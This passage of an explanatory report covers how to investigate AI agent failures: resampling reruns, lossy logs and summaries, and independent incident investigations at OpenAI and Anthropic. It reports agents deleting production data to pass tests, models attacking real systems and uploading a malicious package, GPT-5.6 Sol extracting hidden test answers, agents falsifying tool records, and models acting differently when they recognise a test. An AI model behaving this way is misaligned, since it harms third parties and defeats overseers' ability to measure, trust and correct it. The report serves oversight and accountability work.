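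The vague instruction could also hide the effect of the wrong environment name, because many agents given it may assume that the engineer means the live table and never check which environment they are in. The company should therefore also correct the name in runs with a clear instruction. With only 2 deletions in 50 runs, though, it would need many more runs to measure any further drop.

### What caused this particular run

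A condition can make a failure more common without having caused the particular failure under investigation. Deletion occurred in 36% of runs with the vague instruction and 4% of runs with the clear one. If these rates are accurate, at least (36 − 4)/36, or about 89%, of the deletions under the vague instruction would not have happened under the clear one. An investigator who knew nothing else about the original run could therefore be fairly confident that the vague instruction contributed to the deletion.

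But the transcript may show that this run was unusual. Suppose the agent queried the tool for the environment name immediately before deleting the table, which happened in very few of the reruns. The investigator can restore the transcript and files to the moment after the tool replied and let the agent continue from there many times, which is called resampling. The model's output is partly random, so the agent may act differently each time from the same starting point.

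Suppose the agent deletes the table in 45 of 50 restarts with the original reply, "staging", but in only 5 of 50 when the investigator changes the reply to "production". The wrong name then helped cause this deletion, even though correcting it made almost no difference to the overall deletion rate. Clarifying the instructions will prevent more deletions, but the company also has to repair the tool to prevent another one like this.

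The investigator has to restart the run from a point before the agent wrote "this is the staging copy". Otherwise, the agent would read its own earlier statement alongside the corrected name and might trust the statement. If the investigator has identified a likely decisive error, they can restart just before it. In a very long run, they can restart from the middle and keep halving the stretch in which the outcome seems to have been settled.

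An experiment by Aditya and Gerson shows how far a single run can differ from the average. Kimi K2.5 had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, but could cheat by reading the file that contained it. It cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers restarted the model 29 times from only the first paragraph of its reasoning in one of those six runs, it cheated 25 times.

Anthropic used resampling to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this belief as the explanation.

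If the belief that the systems were not real had caused the attack, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made this evidence clearer. The model acknowledged possible real harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Making a test environment somewhat more realistic would therefore not be an adequate fix.

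Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For this model, stating which systems are off limits would probably help prevent such attacks.

Resampling can also show that a model behaved well by chance. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real, but in most restarts it continued. Anyone who judged the model from the original transcript alone would have overestimated how reliably it stops.

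### What a log needs for a rerun

To restart an agent from a particular step, an investigator needs:

- the complete text the model had read by then;
- the exact model version and its settings;
- the version of the harness, and the tools and permissions it gave the agent;
- the files and databases as they were at that step;
- the replies from outside services.

The last item is difficult because a website or payment service may have changed since the failure, and a rerun must not send real payments. The recorded replies are enough only while the agent repeats its original requests. If it asks for something new, the investigator has to supply an answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate one, but a poor simulation could itself change the agent's behaviour.

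Investigators should run the unchanged version first. If the original failure never recurs in many attempts, the reconstruction may lack something that caused it, or the failure may be rare. In either case, removing a suspected cause and seeing no failures would not show that it caused the original failure.

### When reruns cannot settle the cause

A model may behave differently if it recognises a rerun as a test. In the shutdown experiments, Google DeepMind found that Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply immediately. The share rose to 89% when the instructions warned Gemini about a shutdown. If Gemini thought it was solving a puzzle, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if someone really tried to turn it off.

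Researchers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Aditya and Gerson did this for the email to investors and found almost the same rate of disclosure in both groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic warns in its work on simulated audits that a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The comparison may be evidence that they are safer, but it can't measure how often they would take harmful actions on real systems.

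Sometimes nobody can run the model, as happened after the Hugging Face attack, and developers also routinely retire old models. Substituting a different model is risky. In *AM-Bench* (2026), researchers removed threats to the model and opportunities to misbehave from their test scenarios. Misconduct fell to nearly zero without either, but no two models were vulnerable to the same set of conditions. A developer that wants to investigate later failures should keep a secure, working copy of each model it retires.

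Causes in training are harder to test because rerunning the model with a different input leaves its training unchanged. A researcher has to change the training and repeat it. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes such a test on OLMo 2, which had developed a harmful behaviour during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the pairs by how likely they were to have contributed to the behaviour. They then removed the top 30,000, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, and retrained the model from an earlier saved version. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers had released its intermediate versions and the training data was available.

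Even a developer with full access may not find a single cause. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the bias. That gives Anthropic a possible fix, but it doesn't establish what caused the bias.

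## Shortening a log without hiding the cause

Rerunning an agent requires a nearly complete record, but most people who decide what to change after a failure see a much shorter one. A manager might read one paragraph about the deleted orders table, while an engineer looks at a chart of the month's error codes. There are six common ways to shorten a log, and any of them can remove the detail that identifies the cause.

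| Method | Example | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Keep one run in every hundred | The only run in which the agent looked for the test answers |
| Truncation | Keep the last 1,000 lines | An early mistake, such as misreading a column's unit |
| Error code | Record "timeout" | What the agent was doing when time ran out |
| Score | Record "passed" | Whether the agent did the work or found the answer |
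| Category | File the failure under "incomplete verification" | The column heading that lacked a unit |
| Written summary | "The agent removed an unused table" | The evidence that customers were using the table |

### When a short log is enough

Readers can find a cause in a shortened log only if runs with different causes still look different in it. In the orders case, a reader checking whether the agent deleted the table needs only the log line. To find out why the agent deleted it, they also need the engineer's instruction, the environment tool's reply and the test results, because these differ between the three possible causes.

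In *When the Plan Changes*, Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026) constructed three simulated runs that look identical in a plausible summary. In each run, a team of agents is doing one job when it receives an order to switch to another.

- In one run, an agent confirms that it received the order but continues with the old job.
- In another, an agent continues with the old job because the order never reached it.
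- In the last, an agent attempts a forbidden shortcut and the simulator blocks it.

The summary has the same three entries for all three runs: the team failed, it completed none of the required tasks, and one agent confirmed the order. Yet depending on the run, an engineer would have to change how agents respond to new orders, repair message delivery, or find out why an agent tried to break a rule. Kim and colleagues scripted the runs to prove that different failures can produce the same summary, so the runs don't indicate how often this happens.

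A summary can also omit misconduct that a safeguard stopped. In the same study, an agent scripted to take forbidden shortcuts made 1,533 attempts across the main tests. The simulator blocked them all, so a count of completed violations would have been zero.

### Two hundred timeouts

Suppose a company stops any coding agent that runs for more than 30 minutes and records the failure as "timeout". Last month it recorded 200 timeouts. The full transcripts would show that a slow network held up 120 runs. In another 60, the agent kept retrying a command it didn't have permission to use. In the remaining 20, it spent its time searching for the hidden answers to the tests that would grade its work.

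An engineer who sees only the code might raise the limit to an hour. This would help with the slow network, but the 60 agents would spend another half hour on refused commands and the 20 would have longer to find the answers. If some of the 20 succeeded, their runs would change from "timeout" to "passed", and the monthly chart would show an improvement.

The company could add a single field to the log that holds the last tool call and its result. This would be better than adding the number of tool calls, which would only distinguish agents that are waiting for the network. Those agents make few calls, but the others all make many.

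| What the log keeps | Slow network (120 runs) | Refused permission (60 runs) | Search for answers (20 runs) | Runs a reader can classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | 120 |
| Code and number of calls | Few calls | Many calls | Many calls | 180 |
| Code and last call with its result | Download; no reply | Write to a protected folder; permission denied | Search for test answers; none found | 200 |

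The last column assumes that the reader knows how common each cause is and always picks the most likely one. Given the number of calls, the reader correctly identifies the cause of 90% of the runs but misidentifies every run in which an agent searched for the answers. A company that judged its log by overall accuracy might never learn that its agents were trying to cheat.

An agent might search for answers for 25 minutes and then run an ordinary command just before time runs out. A shortened log that kept only the last call would hide the search, so a count of calls by type and result would be safer.

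A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why later analysis of the codes can't make up for the missing field. If software produces a short log from the full log alone, the short log can't contain more information about the cause than the full log did. In symbols,

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; L)

Here C is the cause, L is the full log and S is the short one. I measures how much, on average, reading a log reduces uncertainty about the cause. In the timeout example, the initial uncertainty is about 1.30 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The code alone removes none of it, because every run has the same code. Adding the number of calls removes 0.97 bits, and adding the last call and its result removes all 1.30.

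The same limit applies to further processing of the short log. An AI model that receives 200 entries reading "timeout" might guess that most were network faults, but it cannot pick out the 20 searches. Someone could still identify them from the original transcripts or from a separate record, such as the file server's log.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the short log keeps everything relevant to the cause, so a log can be both short and adequate. *Argus* (2026) makes a related argument about decisions. A full record is at least as useful as the final result alone, and more useful whenever two records end in the same result but call for different next steps. This holds only if reading takes no effort, so *Argus* defines the best short version as the one that minimises bad decisions and reading effort together. By that standard, a failed attempt belongs in the short version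 if knowing about it would change what someone does next.

A short log should also distinguish "no fault" from "no evidence". Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, tested this on a simulated agent that sets hotel prices. A fault in how it prices nearly full hotels, for instance, would barely affect the averages if its hotels were rarely nearly full. Zhu and Chang divided the agent's behaviour into 24 parts and examined each at three levels of demand. In 17 of the 72 combinations, the agent hadn't met the relevant situations often enough, so their method gave no verdict, and there would have been too little evidence for a dashboard to show them as healthy.

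### Malfunction 54

In a well-known example, an error code on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, concealed a dangerous fault. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

At a cancer centre in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and then changed the setting to electrons. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the documentation explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The code could mean that the dose was either too high or too low, so it did not distinguish a dangerous event from a fairly harmless one. The screen then indicated that the beam was ready, and the operator continued.

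According to Computing Cases, a collection of teaching materials on computer ethics, two engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, spent a day testing the Therac-25 and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. One of them said the machine couldn't overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into use, and it overdosed another patient before shutting down and displaying the same code.

The hospital's physicist then worked out how to trigger the fault and wrote down the steps, which Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator* reproduces. He prepared the room for electron treatment, entered X-rays at the console and then corrected the entry. The correction had to be quick, which helps explain why a day of testing could miss the fault. A log of timestamped keystrokes would have given the engineers the sequence to try.

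Other hospitals had even less information. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment, and staff kept treating her with the machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) notes that nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until after people understood the later accidents.

### Scores that hide how a run succeeded

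A score can hide why a model succeeded, just as an error code can hide why it failed. METR tests AI models on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

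| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The same runs produce estimates ranging from 11.3 to 270 hours, so the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is almost seven working weeks.

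Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. But if it had kept only "passed" or "failed" for each run, it could have calculated only the highest figure.

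Reading transcripts can also show that agents are more capable than their scores suggest. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They focused on tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those on which the more capable agents did worse. AI models reviewed the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

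The researchers found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers left out these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the check of each task, not from the higher average, because removing tasks that nearly every agent fails always raises the average.

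Kirgis and colleagues also found that models with similar scores could behave very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy, for example by granting an improper refund. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, and an AI model judged the conversations. Still, the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models, and the scores don't show it.

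Other transcripts have revealed scores that were too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found eight cases in which agents had located a test's answers online. It also found, only after the evaluation was finished, that one agent supplied with τ-Bench had real test questions among the examples in its instructions.

Sometimes an agent reaches the right answer without doing the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required an agent to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting chart. The agent read the labels in the code for the chart and never ran the programs.

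*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how much a check of the final answer misses. Agents answered questions about building sensors, and a program checked both their answers and their steps, such as whether they had queried the right sensor. Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the answer check. That check alone found every fault in only 14 runs (6.5%), and the step records revealed further faults in the other 202. Kim and Lee chose which steps to require, so a different list would give different figures, and a missed step may not have caused the failure.

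### Summaries that add to the record

A written summary can also introduce claims that the log doesn't support. When the history becomes too long during a run, the software around an agent often asks a model to replace it with a summary, and the agent continues from that.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, analysed 667 of these summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used tool. They used an AI judge to check whether each entry had a source in the agent's tool results or the previous summary.

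| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as names and numbers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 67.7% |
| Requests from the user still to be met | 86.1% |

The judge tended to err towards finding no source, so the true shares are probably lower. But the pattern makes sense because the software prompts the model for plans as well as facts, and the model has to generate the plans itself. Min and Chen collected 29 summary prompts from different agent systems, and 21 of them called for decisions or next steps.

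In one run, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles that the friend had requested. A summary shortened this to an instruction to send the friend the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in a summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and tool results contradicted another three.

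Min and Chen then deleted entries without a source before the agent could read them. Agents solved the same task in all three attempts 2.1% to 8.9% more often, depending on the model and task set. This is good evidence that the unsupported entries were harmful, but it doesn't establish what caused each of the 29 failures.

An auditor therefore needs both the summary and the history it replaced. With only the history, the agent that sent too many titles would seem to have misread the user's request. The summary shows that the agent followed the instructions it was given, but the auditor needs the history to see that the software changed the user's request when summarising it, so the summariser is the part to fix.

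Summaries written for investigators have similar problems. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code too charitably. When a developer supplies only a summary of a model's reasoning, the investigator can't make the comparison.

Simple rules that describe an agent's behaviour can also mislead. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an early version of its system in which a program compressed the record of an agent's actions into patterns and extracted rules from them. The researchers couldn't prove that the patterns reproduced the original record, so a rule might have described something the agent never did. They stopped using the patterns as evidence and kept only figures that anyone can recalculate from the record, such as how often a rule applied.

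### The case for shorter logs

A complete log can be too long for people to review by hand, even if everyone has access to it. Mohl and colleagues report that tests of AI agents can use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. Even a toy problem can produce too much to inspect. *Auditability Is Not One Property* reports about 97,646 log entries from a single training run in which a program learned to balance a pole on a cart.

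Too much information can be dangerous when people have to act on it quickly. In the first minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones, so the operators had to pick out those that mattered. An engineer with 200 complete transcripts has more time, but could still miss the searches for test answers among everything else in them.

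Much of a long log may also be unnecessary. *DataTrace* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for the causes of faults in data systems. The agents were told exactly how the test had failed, but were not given the long build and test log or the list of recent changes. GPT-5's first answer identified the right cause 42% of the time, compared with 43% when it had the log, and its repairs succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 58%. The experiment covered only ten cases, and the agents could still examine the data and the code. But it fits the test for a short log, because the agents still had the precise symptom.

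The best arrangement is usually a short version for everyday use, with the full record still available. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that does this for coding agents. The tool replaces results that seem irrelevant with placeholders, and the AI investigator can reopen any of them when it needs the original text.

### Checking a summary

The simplest safeguard is to link every statement in a summary to the log lines that support it, so that a reader can check "the agent removed an unused table" against what the agent had seen. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends using the same identifier for each action in every version of a record written for different readers, so that later explanations stay consistent with the event. Links don't help with facts that the summary leaves out.

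For that reason, companies also have to keep the raw records, at least until they have investigated the failure. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent recommends removing code that seems redundant, although the raw record shows that one service still uses it when engineers undo an update. A shortened log could easily omit that detail because it describes a rare event. The book advises keeping the kinds of details that settled earlier investigations, since the most prominent details are often not the decisive ones.

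A company with no earlier investigations can start with a few rules. *TRAJDEBUG* shortens each step of a run to three different lengths and tells the model to keep constraints, prohibitions and plans in all of them. In the orders case, even the shortest version would include the instruction to leave production data alone.

Someone should also read a random sample of runs in full. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) instead selects runs to represent each known failure pattern, which saves time because most failures repeat. But selecting runs by error signals could group all 200 timeouts into one pattern. Random sampling doesn't require anyone to have already noticed how the timeouts differ.

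Mohl and colleagues calculated how many runs to read. If a problem affects a share r of runs and a reader notices it with probability s when it is there, the chance of finding no sign of it in n runs is

(1 − r × s)ⁿ

If a person notices 80% of problems and a problem affects 5% of runs, the chance of missing it in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. An AI reader that notices only half of the problems would need to read about 120 transcripts for the same confidence. In the timeout example, searches for answers occur in 10% of runs, so a person would need to read about 36 transcripts.

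The most direct check is to compare readers who see only the summary with readers who see the full log. Min and Chen ran a version of this comparison with agents that read the logs while working on tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84.1% of 168 tasks with its full history and 76.8% with OpenClaw's summaries, so the summaries had lost or distorted something the agent needed.

The evidence on auditing is thinner. Mohl and colleagues cite a study by Tu and colleagues in which an AI auditor looked for flaws in two benchmarks. On one, giving the auditor full transcripts raised the share of known flaws it found from 83.3% to 91.7% with one model. On the other, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, the results were inconsistent. Because the benchmarks also differed in other ways, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of summarising.

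A company could run a cleaner comparison on its own failures by giving one group of engineers summaries of 40 timeouts and another group the full transcripts of the same runs, then asking both to name the cause and propose a fix. The engineers with transcripts will make mistakes too, so someone should check each disagreement against the log, and rerun the agent if the log doesn't settle it. Where the summary misled its readers, the company should add the detail that settled the disagreement.

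## Reporting a failure to people outside the organisation

An engineer who doubts a summary of a failure can open the transcript behind it, but a customer, a regulator or an injured person usually can't. Suppose the company in the orders case tells its customers that a configuration error destroyed their order history, when the agent actually deleted the table to make a test pass. The customers can't check the claim because the records are all on the company's servers, so they may go on trusting an agent that takes shortcuts.

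Proof that nobody has altered the log wouldn't help outsiders much, because the company still chooses which entries to show. They need access to the full log and to a second record that the company doesn't control, or they need an investigator they trust to have had that access.

A company that agrees to share its records has to decide who will see them. A regulator can order a change, whereas a researcher may be better able to notice that a proposed cause doesn't fit the transcript. The company also has to decide how much to share. A complete transcript may contain working passwords, but a summary may omit the detail that identifies the cause.

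An early report warns other users of the same tool. If the company doesn't know the cause yet, it can report the events first and label any cause as provisional. Someone also needs final authority over the text. The company can delete a password from an investigator's report without changing the findings, but if it deletes a sentence saying that the agent had information showing it was connected to production, readers will draw the wrong conclusion about what to fix.

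### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, braked and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The car's cameras and software recorded all of this. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. One camera had the woman's lower legs in view until the final stop, but the software didn't track them.

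Regulators learned about the dragging more slowly.

- On 3 October, Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it aloud in the meetings. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left it out.
- California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw that day ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this account of the meeting.
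- On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.
- In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct. The firm reported in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. Staff had intended to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting media reports that blamed the crash on their car instead of the other driver.

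Federal prosecutors took a harsher view. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met the conditions. The admission is hard to reconcile with a simple failure of coordination, although it concerned one written report, while Quinn Emanuel had examined the conduct of Cruise's staff more broadly. Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500, which brought the total to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more.

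The omission mattered for safety because the missing part of the record indicated what needed fixing. Regulators who knew only that another driver caused the crash and that Cruise's car braked quickly had little reason to ask for a change to its software. Regulators who also knew about the dragging could ask why the car had moved again.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Cruise could choose and pay its own investigators. After the Hugging Face attack became public, METR proposed that AI companies systematically track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

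Investigators would first establish what kind of misconduct occurred. METR wants them to find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its origin. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

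To answer these questions, METR asks for much more than a log. The table compares METR's list with what the outside researchers had when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

| What METR asks for | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most with small gaps |
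| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of training data, for example to count similar incidents | Origins in training outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining with parts of the data removed | Origins in training outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Investigators can use transcripts and reruns to test what prompted the attack, but they need the training data to find out why the model tended to break rules when given impossible tasks.

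The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed. The agreement left out training and OpenAI's planned fixes, so the independent account covers what the agents did and how they reasoned, but only OpenAI has given an account of how training may have led to that behaviour.

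### The dispute over the terms at OpenAI

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days and limited their review to the week of the attack. The last point slightly overstates the limit, because the agreed period began on 26 June, although virtually all the data Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, before the period began, and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after it ended.

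OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the broad scope and terms of the work. The researchers worked with OpenAI on how to describe the redactions, and changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to its comments. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing they needed.

An investigator may also hold back without being told to, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the process, including an option for companies to withdraw silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and, in some cases, left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Any careful investigator might drop such claims, but readers can't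 judge whether METR was right to omit them.

Wijk and colleagues argue that early access was very valuable, even though OpenAI's understanding of the attack was still changing while they worked. They had planned to spend only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

The results partly support them. The outside report appeared about six weeks after the attack, described falsified tool records in OpenAI's transcripts and differed from OpenAI on the agents' main motive, so OpenAI's control over the text didn't force the researchers to adopt its account. But a good investigation of the agents' reasoning can't make up for an agreement that excludes training and remedies. Companies could still give investigators early access and avoid this problem by publishing a first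 report on the events, then letting the same investigators return to examine the cause.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, its first disclosure that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It then agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

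The arrangement led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident before METR had published anything. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One of them showed that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The review found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

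Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Its reruns cast doubt on that explanation, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said. A reader acting on the July post would have fixed the internet connection, which was necessary, but might not have asked for changes to the models.

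METR's agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR can ask for transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms look considerably better than those at OpenAI. Anthropic has also published the whole transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of that run without waiting for METR.

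Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described METR's investigation as under way in October 2026. METR appears not to have published any findings from it by early November. It did publish a report on Anthropic that month, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this was separate from the incident investigation.

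The November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had deep access and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

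Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that concern METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The formal right to redact can be a poor guide to how open a report is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. The review relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written. The company had much more to protect when METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed its researchers.

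Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for continuing work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

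Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. It will pay Accenture for similar work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

### What the law requires

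These agreements are voluntary. Painter (2026), METR's president, argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented because companies don't have to report such incidents. US federal law generally doesn't require them to, but the EU and some US states have begun to require reports.

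| Law | Deadline for reporting | When it applies | Events or causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | In practice, with the delayed high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 | Events first; the provider must then investigate |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Events and possible corrective measures |
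| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 | Events |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 | Events |

Article 73 comes closest to requiring an explanation. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It can establish this without knowing why the system failed. In the orders case, the company could show that the agent deleted the table and still not know which of the three causes was responsible. But the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that retrained its agent the day after a failure could break this rule and destroy the evidence needed to explain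 the failure.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail. Companies that sign it commit to reporting the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. These reports would be a good basis for choosing a fix, but they go to the authorities and the public may never see them.

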